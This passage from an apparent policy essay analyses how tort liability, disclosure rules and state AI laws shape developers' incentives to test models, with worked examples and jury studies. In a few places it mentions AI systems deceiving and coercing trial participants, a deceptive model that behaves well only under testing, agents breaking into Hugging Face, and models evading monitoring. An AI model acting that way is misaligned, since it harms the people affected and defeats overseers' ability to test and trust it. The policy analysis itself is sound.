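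*Informational Properties of Liability Regimes* finds that outsiders learn more from fault-based judgments only if the evidence about the defendant's conduct is informative enough. Otherwise, the judgments can add noise. A jury that misunderstood a technical argument about testing could damage a careful developer's reputation. Publicity gives companies another reason not to write down what they suspect.

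### When the developer cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion after the safer release and $5 trillion after the riskier one. The riskier release is more profitable.

Suppose the developer has $900 billion and would earn an extra $2 billion from the riskier release. Under strict liability, its expected loss is 1% of $900 billion, or $9 billion, with either release. It therefore chooses the riskier one, even though this adds $40 billion to the expected harm.

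Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. If that gave the developer a 50% chance of escaping liability, its expected loss would halve to $4.5 billion, and it would be better off choosing the safer release, even though the riskier one would earn an extra $2 billion. But Ramakrishnan concedes that the chance might be small where a clear malfunction counts as evidence of carelessness. If it were only 5%, the safer release would save the developer $450 million, less than the $2 billion it would give up, so it would choose the riskier one.

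In another of his examples, a developer with $5 billion must choose a safety programme to guard against a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns work out what each choice would cost:

| Price of the programme | Chance of catastrophe | Price plus expected harm | Price plus expected payout under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
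| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The most expensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the cheapest. Negligence reduces the insolvency problem in this example but does not solve it. If courts treated the $50 million programme as reasonable care, the developer could buy it and owe nothing after a catastrophe. If courts insisted on the $200 million programme, the developer would do better to buy the cheapest one and risk bankruptcy.

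### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil agrees that compensation cannot deter a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, without telling anyone, deceives and coerces people into taking part. The drug makes 100 of them ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

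Courts would have to change the law to allow this. The punitive award is 200 times the compensation, far above the ratios the Supreme Court normally accepts. Weil would also drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, which he thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. That would partly answer Ramakrishnan, because a developer could no longer avoid punitive damages by staying ignorant.

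Even liability that ignores what the developer knew could make it risky for a developer to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If its own researchers had put that chance at 0.2%, the plaintiffs would show the estimate to the jury. A developer with no estimate would be better off only if the jury settled on a lower figure. A jury that had seen the system deceive people might well choose a higher one.

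The plan also works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. An award of $2 billion covers the full $1 trillion risk only if there are about 500 near misses for every catastrophe. If there were ten, each award would have to be $100 billion, which most companies could not pay. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his approach fails for risks that give no warning. Hubinger's deceptive model, which behaves well until it can do serious damage, is that kind of risk. Weil says society might need a regulator to approve models before release for such risks.

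Developers might also prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training a model to avoid only the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits. Weil acknowledges the problem and would tie punitive damages closely to whether preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk, which would be hard for a jury to decide.

Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance, with the required amount rising as models become more dangerous. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would combine strict liability with a cap, as American law does for nuclear power, to make the risk easier to insure. Weil rejects a cap because it would leave the public to bear the worst losses. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to do that for the most capable AI.

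A developer could not deploy its model unless it could get affordable insurance or raise enough money to cover itself. Weil admits that this is partly a form of advance regulation. He expects developers to persuade insurers at least partly by showing that their systems are safe, so a company that had never tested its model might pay a higher premium or get no cover.

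## The case for a legal duty to investigate

Insurers can refuse to cover a developer that has never tested its model. A duty to investigate would turn that commercial pressure into a legal obligation to look for the model's dangers. A court or regulator would judge the developer by how well it had looked.

Supporters of a duty to investigate don't want developers to benefit from ignorance about their models or be penalized for what they learn. The duty removes much of the advantage of ignorance, but it does less to protect developers from being penalized for what they find, since a log of dangerous schedules could still expose them to punitive damages.

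A developer that finds dangerous schedules and releases its chatbot unchanged has still met its duty to investigate. Supporters therefore need a second duty, such as ordinary negligence, to cover what the developer does with its results.

### The expert manufacturer in *Borel*

For more than fifty years, American product law has included a duty to test. Clarence Borel breathed asbestos dust while installing insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969. He developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and then a cancer that killed him before his suit against the insulation manufacturers came to trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld the verdict against them. Doctors had been publishing research on asbestosis for decades, yet no manufacturer had tested how its products affected the workers who used them.

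The court held the manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. Experts keep up with the science, so the law presumes that a manufacturer knows what researchers have published. A manufacturer must also test its own products rather than wait for others to report a danger, and it must do more research where the danger is greater.

*Borel* therefore sets a demanding standard for constructive knowledge. A start-up selling a medical chatbot could not excuse itself by saying that none of its staff had read the research on how language models handle dosing questions. If that research did not cover seizure drugs, the start-up would have to test its own chatbot on them.

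The epilepsy patient might still struggle to use *Borel*. The court applied Texas products liability law, so he would first have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product. He would also have to show what the missing test would have revealed, which is easy if the chatbot writes the same schedule whenever anyone asks but hard if it failed once at the end of a long conversation.

Some courts do not accept failure to test as a separate claim. Pennsylvania's Superior Court refused to recognise it in *Viguers v. Philip Morris* (2003). The usual reasoning is that an untested product injures people only if it has a defect or lacks a warning, and the law already covers both. On that view, nobody can enforce a duty to test against a developer whose untested model has not yet hurt anyone.

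### Making companies produce the missing knowledge

A company that does not test its product is also harder to sue. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) explains that people who blame a chemical for their illness must prove causation, and that courts often require proof that exposure doubled their risk. If nobody has studied the chemical, these plaintiffs may be unable to make even a preliminary case.

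In *The Knowledge Remedy* (2020), the law professor Alexandra Lahav proposes a way to fill that gap. If a company should have researched its product's dangers and failed to, a court could make it pay for the research, even if the plaintiffs cannot yet prove that the product made them ill.

A 2005 settlement worked in much this way. DuPont had released a chemical called C8 from a plant in West Virginia, contaminating local drinking water. The company agreed to pay for a panel of independent epidemiologists. It also agreed that if residents later sued, it would not dispute that C8 could cause any disease the panel linked to it. The panel drew on data from about 69,000 residents, and by 2012 it had found probable links between C8 and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

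This remedy would add little in the epilepsy case. Nobody doubts that stopping the drug can cause a seizure, and anyone with a saved copy of the model could run the missing test in a day. The remedy is better suited to harms that develop slowly. If families claim that months of conversation with a chatbot deepen users' delusions, researchers may need to follow thousands of people to test this, and the developer holds most of the transcripts.

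Wendy Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) builds on Lahav's idea. Wagner, a law professor, argues that some companies find it cheaper to control research on a harmful activity than to stop the activity. She would change liability rules to require large companies to disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning about widespread harms. The doctrine of wilful blindness, by contrast, lets a court treat a company as if it knew of a danger but does not require anyone to find out how serious the danger is.

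Lin proposes making failure to test a chemical a public nuisance, even if no one has been injured. A public nuisance is the legal wrong of interfering with a right that the whole community shares. He argues that untested chemicals put public health at risk and that the lack of information stops governments and individuals from protecting themselves.

Lin cites a 1998 study by the Environmental Protection Agency of roughly 3,000 chemicals that America made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It found no public toxicity data for nearly half of them and a full set of basic data for only 7%. Lin attributes the missing data to rational decisions by manufacturers not to test, since testing is expensive, they cannot easily profit from the results, and the law generally restricts a chemical only after someone has demonstrated harm.

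California's nuisance claim against OpenAI came after agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under Lin's theory, a state could sue a developer before any of its agents escaped, for failing to check whether they could. A court might well refuse to allow such a suit. In *State v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it would not extend public nuisance law to the making, marketing and selling of lawful products.

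Lin turned to the courts partly because he expected strong political resistance to a law requiring comprehensive testing. He also feared that such a law might drive useful chemicals off the market. Bathaee objects to transparency rules for AI on similar grounds.

### Ramakrishnan's four options

Ramakrishnan suggests four ways a legislature could penalise a failure to investigate. Each would apply only after a developer had lost a tort suit.

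1. The developer pays a penalty or extra damages if it did not discover the harmful incident and disclose it to the public or the government. A milder version would spare a developer that had taken reasonable steps to do so.
2. The developer pays a penalty or extra damages if it did not employ competent, credibly independent outsiders to look periodically for risks of that kind.
3. If the harm was catastrophic and the developer had employed no such outsiders, its officers and directors must compensate the victims personally.
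4. If the harm was catastrophic and the developer skipped a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used, it faces penalties or extra damages and its officers and directors are personally liable. The victims must show that the missing precaution was plausibly a cause of the harm.

Under the rules on disclosure and outside evaluators, the epilepsy patient could collect more than his losses if nobody inside or outside the company had ever looked for dangerous medical advice. He would not have to prove that anyone consciously disregarded a risk, as he would for punitive damages, so the extra damages would fall on developers that had not looked for the danger.

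The extra damages for concealment might have to be very large to make a developer disclose what it finds. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has cost another company $1 million, and that the victim has a 10% chance of tracing the loss to the developer if the developer stays silent. Silence then costs the developer $100,000 on average, while disclosure costs about $1 million. The extra damages would have to exceed $9 million before disclosure became cheaper.

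Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change can fully offset the incentives that liability creates. Very large awards are also limited by the fact that a company cannot pay more than it owns. He adds that a developer facing a ruinous claim may take on more risky projects before the verdict, hoping to earn enough to survive. In AI, that could mean racing even faster to build superhuman systems. Personal liability would give directors more to lose, but their combined wealth would not cover the damage from a catastrophe.

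He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give independent parties, whether government officials or private firms, the power to check that work before anyone is hurt. The companies employ most of the leading experts, so society depends on them for much of its knowledge of AI's dangers. He therefore finds it disturbing that tort law discourages them from investigating.

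Ramakrishnan has changed his mind. In a 2024 Wall Street Journal article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that such capabilities are emerging.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have since passed laws that require developers to look for some risks before anyone is hurt. California passed the first, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*), and late amendments brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

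| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Published documents | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
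| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and concern only catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

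A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, how it tests whether a model has reached them and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally, but none of these requirements would help the epilepsy patient.

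Illinois's main innovation is the audit. Auditors cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to what they find. They can see the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of their report within 30 days. An earlier version of New York's bill contained a similar requirement, but lawmakers dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed also delays the safety framework until 2028, so the audits would begin at the same time as the framework they are meant to check.

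The reporting duties still depend on what a developer knows. In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In Illinois, it has 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, which leaves less room to wait for certainty. In both states, the deadline never starts if the developer doesn't notice the incident.

California's definition of an incident is narrow too. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether this law required OpenAI to report the attack.

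### Why none of the three laws sets a minimum

None of these laws requires a developer to understand its model or do any particular amount of testing. Developers choose their own thresholds and methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The company could also abandon a promise by publishing a new policy.

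The law may require more than that. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so California's attorney general could argue that a statement admitting the developer does nothing is not a framework. A developer must also justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. But a developer with a minimal protocol could probably comply, and the Illinois auditors would mostly check whether it had followed that protocol.

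The penalties may even encourage developers to write less demanding testing protocols. A developer that runs 9,000 tests after promising 10,000 has broken its framework, while one that promises and runs only 100 has complied. California can collect at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to the law's main duties. A fine that small gives a company little reason to test more, but its lawyers may still advise it to promise fewer tests.

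New York came closer to a minimum standard. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. Although the ban would not itself have required developers to understand their models, a developer that could not explain a dangerous behaviour might have found it hard to show that the risk was reasonable.

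Defenders of the state laws see the lack of a minimum standard as an advantage for now. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, warns that lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious dangers. California's law lets companies design their own precautions and produces evidence for better rules later.

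The Carnegie team does not think the current law is enough. It wants California to strengthen the evaluation of models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also thinks the state has yet to settle how much detail a framework should contain. California could therefore make the duty more demanding through how it applies the law.

Congress may settle the matter first. Stan reports that the Senate draft allowing the government to block unsafe models would also override state AI laws. In *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, Stiffler (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a framework in October 2026 with mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing. Once written, mandatory standards could supply the minimum that the states left out.

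### How much investigation is enough

The main objection to a duty to investigate is that nobody can say in advance when a developer has done enough. A developer can always test its model on one more drug in one more kind of conversation, and a jury that has just heard about a patient's seizure may think it obvious which test the company should have run.

For ordinary risks, courts can use the method Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. A court can apply the same reasoning to decide whether a developer should have tested its model.

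Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a year about stopping seizure drugs, and in 3% of them it gives a dangerous schedule for tapering off. If one in 300 of these schedules leads to a seizure, and each seizure costs $200,000, the chatbot causes ten seizures and $2 million of harm a year. Suppose also that it costs $20,000 to have a doctor check the chatbot's answers in 1,000 test conversations. Even if the developer thought there was only a 5% chance that its chatbot had this problem, the expected harm would be $100,000 a year, five times the cost of the test. The developer should therefore run the test, provided that fixing the problem is cheap.

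Suppose the developer has fixed the problem and could spend another $2 million testing 100,000 more conversations to catch a failure that occurs once in 30,000. That failure would cause about $2,000 of harm a year, so a court should not demand the test. People will dispute the cases between these extremes, as they do with most precautions in negligence law. But a developer that ran no tests could not claim that the standard was too vague to follow.

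A regulator could also set an acceptable failure rate and calculate how many tests are needed to show that a model meets it. If 1,000 conversations produce no dangerous schedule, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in 1,000. To show that it is below three in a million, the developer would need about a million conversations without a failure. This method works only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both. Hubinger's deceptive model would behave differently in tests, so it could pass any number of them.

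The objection is much stronger for catastrophes. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that an agent will attack a water utility, so a court cannot compare the cost of investigating that risk with the harm that investigating would prevent. A law could at least name the dangers that every developer must examine, as the EU's code of practice does. A developer that ignored water systems altogether would then be in breach, but the law would still not settle how thoroughly the others had to investigate.

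Ramakrishnan's option of comparing a developer's precautions with its rivals' is more practical, because the court looks at what a comparable company actually did. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a precedent for this approach, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radio. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but at least one did, and the appeals court held the tugs' owners liable.

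A developer can meet this standard only if it knows what its rivals do. The frameworks and reports that the three states require would help, as would the Illinois audits. A court deciding whether a developer had done enough to find out if its model could help someone attack water systems could read what the developer's competitors had published. But if those competitors had tested only for help with biological weapons, the court would have nothing to compare the developer's work with.

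## When each rule makes a developer choose to test

A court can compare a developer's testing with its competitors' only if at least one competitor had a reason to test. Economists who study liability have worked out when a company benefits from looking for a danger and when it is better off not looking.

### Shavell's result and Wagner's objection

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, explains in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) why strict liability should lead a company to take the right amount of care. The company pays for both its precautions and the harm it causes, so the choice that minimizes its own costs also minimizes society's.

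In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Shavell considered a company that does not know whether its activity is dangerous but can pay to find out. According to the summary in Goeschl and Pfrommer's *Learning by Negligence* (2015), he found that strict liability gives the company the right incentive both to investigate and to take care. Negligence does too if the court judges the company against one that had done a sensible amount of research, but not if the court asks only whether the company took reasonable care given what it actually knew.

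Strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm its product causes only if the victims can prove that the product caused it. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that Shavell mistakenly assumed that victims can get this evidence from somebody other than the manufacturer. She writes about illnesses such as cancer, which may appear decades after exposure to a chemical. The manufacturer is best placed to do the research that victims need but can decline to do it, and government laboratories cannot do enough to make up for this. By 1987 they had run animal cancer tests on 308 of the 594 substances that federal agencies had nominated.

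A manufacturer that does research and finds a danger creates evidence that people could use to sue it. A manufacturer that does no research therefore has what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Courts make the victim bear the burden of both kinds of uncertainty. Showing with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million would take about six million rodents, so nobody runs that experiment. AI developers have less of an excuse for not testing, because asking a chatbot the same question three million times is feasible.

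Wagner accepts that her argument may not apply to injuries that appear immediately, such as the epilepsy patient's seizure. Her argument is stronger when an AI agent damages a company's systems and leaves no trace of its origin.

### A test that costs $1 million

Suppose a developer can test its AI agent for a certain hazard before release. In this example, whose figures are all invented, the test costs $1 million. There is a 20% chance that the agent has the hazard, which would cause $50 million of harm. If the test finds the hazard, the developer fixes it completely for $10 million.

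The developer pays $1 million for the test and has a 20% chance of paying $10 million for the fix, so testing costs it $3 million on average. Testing prevents $10 million of harm on average, so society gains $7 million. Whether the developer gains depends on what the law makes it pay if it does not test.

| Rule | Average cost of not testing | The developer tests if |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for known risks | Nothing | It never does |
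| Strict liability | $10 million × the chance that victims prove their case | That chance is above 30% |
| Multiplied damages for failing to investigate | $10 million × that chance × the multiplier | The chance times the multiplier is above 0.30 |
| No release without the test | The value of the release | The release is worth more than $3 million |

Under the known-risk rule, the developer saves $3 million by staying ignorant. A negligence rule has the same effect if the court considers only what the developer knew. Installing the fix without testing would cost $10 million and prevent $10 million of harm on average, so an ignorant developer would not be careless to leave it out. Ignorance no longer protects the developer if the court also considers what it should have known, because the test was clearly worth running.

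In this example, strict liability makes the developer test if victims usually win. If they can prove their case just 20% of the time, not testing costs the developer only $2 million, so it will not test. In Wagner's extreme case, where only the developer's own research could prove causation, a developer that does not test pays nothing. Strict liability then discourages testing just as much as the known-risk rule does.

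Doubling the damages for failure to investigate would raise that $2 million to $4 million, and the developer would test. Heavier liability for opaque models could work the same way if testing made a model count as less opaque. But if victims could prove their case only 1% of the time, the multiplier would have to be more than 30. The developer would then owe over $1.5 billion for $50 million of harm, and might be unable to pay. No multiplier helps if victims can never prove their case. Rules that make proof easier, such as the EU's presumptions, are more useful in these cases.

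A rule that requires the test before release does not depend on victims. The developer tests if the release is worth more than $3 million to it. If the developer could also cancel the release after a bad result, it would test for any release worth more than $1.25 million, because it would have an 80% chance of a clean result and would never have to pay for the fix. The rule may, however, stop a model that is worth little to its developer but a lot to the public.

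Wagner provides some evidence that such requirements lead companies to test, though she criticizes how agencies enforce them. In the 1980s there was enough information to at least partly assess the health hazards of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, which the law required companies to test. For largely unregulated chemicals, the figure was about 10%.

### When the fix removes only half the harm

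Developers can seldom remove a hazard from a model completely. Suppose the $10 million fix prevents only half the harm, leaving $25 million. Suppose also that victims prove their case 70% of the time if there is no test record and 90% of the time if there is one, because the record shows that the model could behave dangerously. Under strict liability, the average costs are:

| | If the developer tests | If it does not |
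|---|---|---|
| Test | $1 million | None |
| Fix | $2 million | None |
| Damages | $4.5 million | $7 million |
| Developer's total | $7.5 million | $7 million |
| Harm to victims | $5 million | $10 million |
| Society's total (test, fix and harm) | $8 million | $10 million |

The developer saves $500,000 by not testing, although testing would save society $2 million. It chooses not to test because the test record would improve victims' chance of winning in court. If a legal privilege kept the record out of court, victims would have a 70% chance of winning whether or not the developer tested. Testing would then cost the developer $6.5 million, and it would go ahead.

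This is Ramakrishnan's objection about evidence under strict liability, put in monetary terms. In this example, raising an untested developer's damages by 8% would make testing cheaper than not testing, so a small change to the liability rules would be enough, although he doubts that changing them can solve the problem. His doubt is more convincing where victims rarely win or the developer cannot pay, because no realistic increase in damages would then be large enough.

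Negligence, which Ramakrishnan prefers, could also solve the problem here. A developer that ran the test and installed the fix could argue that it took reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining harm. Suppose that having to prove carelessness cuts victims' chance of winning against a developer that didn't test from 70% to 50%. Not testing then costs the developer $5 million. Testing costs $3 million plus whatever the developer owes for the remaining harm, so it is cheaper if victims of that harm win less than 40% of the time.

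Wagner doubts that companies can rely on such a defence, because courts disagree about it and plaintiffs typically choose where to sue. Even in a court that excuses manufacturers whose research was state of the art, a manufacturer loses that protection if a jury decides that its research fell slightly short, and the plaintiff can then use the results against it.

Negligence can also reward too much testing, because a company that meets the standard of care escapes liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, report that Shavell and Louis Kaplow reached this conclusion in another 1992 article. Suppose the test cost $6 million instead of $1 million. Testing and applying the half-effective fix would cost society $13 million, including the remaining harm, while not testing would cost $10 million. But a developer that was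 certain to lose in court if it didn't test would spend $8 million on the test and the fix to avoid owing $10 million. A court can prevent this waste by refusing to blame a developer for skipping a test that cost more than it was worth.

### The general condition

The same reasoning works for other figures. Let:

- *T* be the cost of the test and *F* the cost of the fix;
- *q* be the chance that the hazard exists and *H* the harm it would cause;
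- *r* be the share of that harm that the fix removes;
- *a* be the chance that victims prove their case if the developer has not tested, and *b* the chance if it has;
- *m* be the multiplier on damages for not testing, which is 1 if there is no extra penalty.

Under a liability rule, a developer that fixes what it finds will test if

*T* + *qF* + (1 − *r*)*qHb* < *mqHa*.

The left side is the cost of the test and the fix, plus the damages for harm that the fix does not prevent. The right side is the average cost of not testing. Society gains from the test if

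*T* + *qF* < *rqH*.

When victims always win and there is no extra penalty, *a*, *b* and *m* all equal 1 and the two conditions are identical, which is Shavell's result for strict liability. Under a known-risk rule, *a* is zero, so the developer never tests. Under a release requirement, the right side of the developer's condition becomes the value of the release.

Under this condition, a test record doesn't discourage testing if the fix removes all the harm, because *r* is then 1 and *b* drops out. But no fix can undo harm that has already happened. Testing a model already in use may give past victims the evidence they lacked, so the developer has less reason to test than it had before release.

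### What the calculation leaves out

Developers also test because it helps them sell a better product. If a test improved the agent's reliability enough to bring in another $3 million, the developer would run it even under a known-risk rule. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) shows that a company may take care without any threat of liability if customers can see how careful it is, because they will pay more for a safer product. If customers cannot see this, the company does only the minimum. Customers can notice a chatbot's mistakes, but they cannot easily tell how thoroughly its developer has tested it for rare failures. They may also care less about a hazard that threatens only outsiders, such as the companies an agent might hack.

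Some engineers would want to run the test regardless of its effect on the company's legal bills. But Wagner cites research by George Eads and Peter Reuter that found little sign that professional ethics greatly affected the safety of American products. Engineers worked in larger teams and usually could not decide the outcome. The commitment of top management mattered most. Wagner also notes that managers who put off dealing with a slow-moving danger may have changed jobs before anyone is hurt. Managers at AI companies have less temptation to delay when the harm follows soon after release.

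Insurance can make ignorance more attractive. In the example of the half-effective fix, if victims always win, an untested developer could insure itself fully for $10 million. A developer that tests has an 80% chance of paying only the $1 million for the test and a 20% chance of finding the hazard and paying $36 million: $1 million for the test, $10 million for the fix and $25 million to insure against the remaining harm. Testing costs $8 million on average, but a company that could not survive a $36 million bill may prefer to pay the certain $10 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that, for this reason, information can have negative value to a company under both strict liability and negligence. An insurer could prevent this by refusing to cover an untested model.

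The calculation also assumes that the test always finds the hazard. If it found the hazard only half the time, the developer would test under strict liability only if victims won more than 40% of their cases, instead of 30%, even if the fix removed the hazard completely. A worse test reduces the damages less, so the developer has less reason to pay for it. The test may be worth nothing against a deceptive model of the kind Hubinger describes.

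Some dangers appear only when many people use a product. Goeschl and Pfrommer cite a study's claim that more than half of approved drugs later turn out to have serious side effects that trials missed. They argue that strict liability may keep a new technology off the market altogether, in which case nobody learns how dangerous it is. A carefully designed negligence rule could let the users who benefit most go ahead, and everyone would learn from their experience. This argument depends on the public being able to see what happens. A chatbot's conversations are mostly visible only to its developer, so the public may learn much less from wider use.

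### When developers must publish what they find

A law that makes companies disclose their test results can discourage them from testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Once companies have this information, the public is better off if they must reveal it. But a company gains more from testing if it can publish good results and withhold bad ones.

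Suppose a test costs $1 million and has an 80% chance of a good result. Publishing a good result would raise the developer's profits by $2 million, and publishing a bad one would lower them by $6 million. If the developer must publish the result either way, testing raises its profits by an average of $400,000 before the cost of the test, so it would lose money on average by testing.

Now suppose the developer is allowed to stay silent. Customers don't know whether a silent developer has found a problem or never looked, so they trust it a little less, and it loses $1 million. A developer that doesn't test always loses that amount. One that tests has an 80% chance of gaining $2 million and a 20% chance of losing $1 million, so it gains $1.4 million on average. Testing therefore makes it $2.4 million better off on average, before the cost of the test, so the developer tests.

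Silence about bad results still hurts customers, so either rule can be better for the public. Polinsky and Shavell find the same under negligence. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference in their model, because customers know the company will compensate them for any injury and so have no reason to care about the results. Daughety and Reinganum point out that customers do care when compensation is incomplete, as it would be for a patient who could not prove his case.

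The problem would disappear if the government could perfectly control how much companies tested, because it could then make them disclose everything without reducing what they learned. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, American rules require manufacturers to test a bicycle's brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. California, New York and Illinois let developers decide how much to test, so a developer that fears bad publicity from publishing its results can choose a less thorough test.

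## What firms and juries have done when knowledge brings liability

The record a test leaves discourages testing only if juries or regulators hold it against the company. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, studied whether juries do this by asking ordinary people to act as jurors.

### How mock jurors treat a company that weighed a risk

In his first experiment, *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), 489 people eligible for jury service read about fatal accidents in a car whose electrical system the company could have redesigned for $400 per vehicle. The redesign would have cost $40 million in total, or $4 million for each of the ten deaths it was expected to prevent. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the design. After reading standard jury instructions, participants decided whether to add punitive damages,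 and how much.

Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done before the accidents. A follow-up with 206 people, which Viscusi reported in *Punitive Damages* (2002), tried two further accounts. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, summarises the results:

| What the company did | Jurors who favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
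| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis that valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis that valued each life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer did an analysis and the company ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
| An analysis, with an explanation that similar studies had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The federal road safety agency used the $3 million figure at the time. A company that valued lives at $3 million and declined to spend $4 million to save each one was therefore following the government's method. Jurors still set a median award against it ten times as high as against the company that did no analysis.

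Viscusi suspects that jurors treated the $3 million price on a life as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message. If so, that figure raised the award, and the company's knowledge of the danger may have mattered less. The log of 30 dangerous tapering schedules contains no such figure, so jurors might react to it less strongly.

Ignorance also gave the company little protection from punitive damages. When it had done no analysis and had thought there might be some risk but not a significant one, 85% of jurors still favoured them. The explanation about other safety improvements brought the median award back down to $1 million. The share of jurors who favoured punitive damages was also nine points lower with the explanation, but with groups of about 100 people, that gap could be chance.

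In all these accounts, the company left the danger in place until people had died. The experiments therefore cannot show how jurors would treat a developer that found 30 dangerous schedules, fixed 28 of them and released its chatbot.

Other scholars have questioned how much such experiments reveal about real trials. Participants answered a survey alone, whereas real jurors hear both sides' lawyers and argue with one another. MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result should surprise nobody after the outcry over the Ford Pinto, which Ford had declined to make safer for $11. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar argued that a wider programme of mock-jury research, to which Viscusi contributed, contained errors and overreached. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the US Supreme Court declined to rely on research from that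 programme because Exxon had partly funded it.

### What carmakers did after the verdicts

Real juries have also punished companies that put their calculations in writing. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs' lawyers had a 1973 memo in which an engineer valued each life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59.

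The jury may have been punishing GM for a bad decision rather than for analysing it. By Viscusi's own calculation, preventing those fires was worth about $77 per car under economists' estimates at the time of the trial, so GM should have moved the tank.

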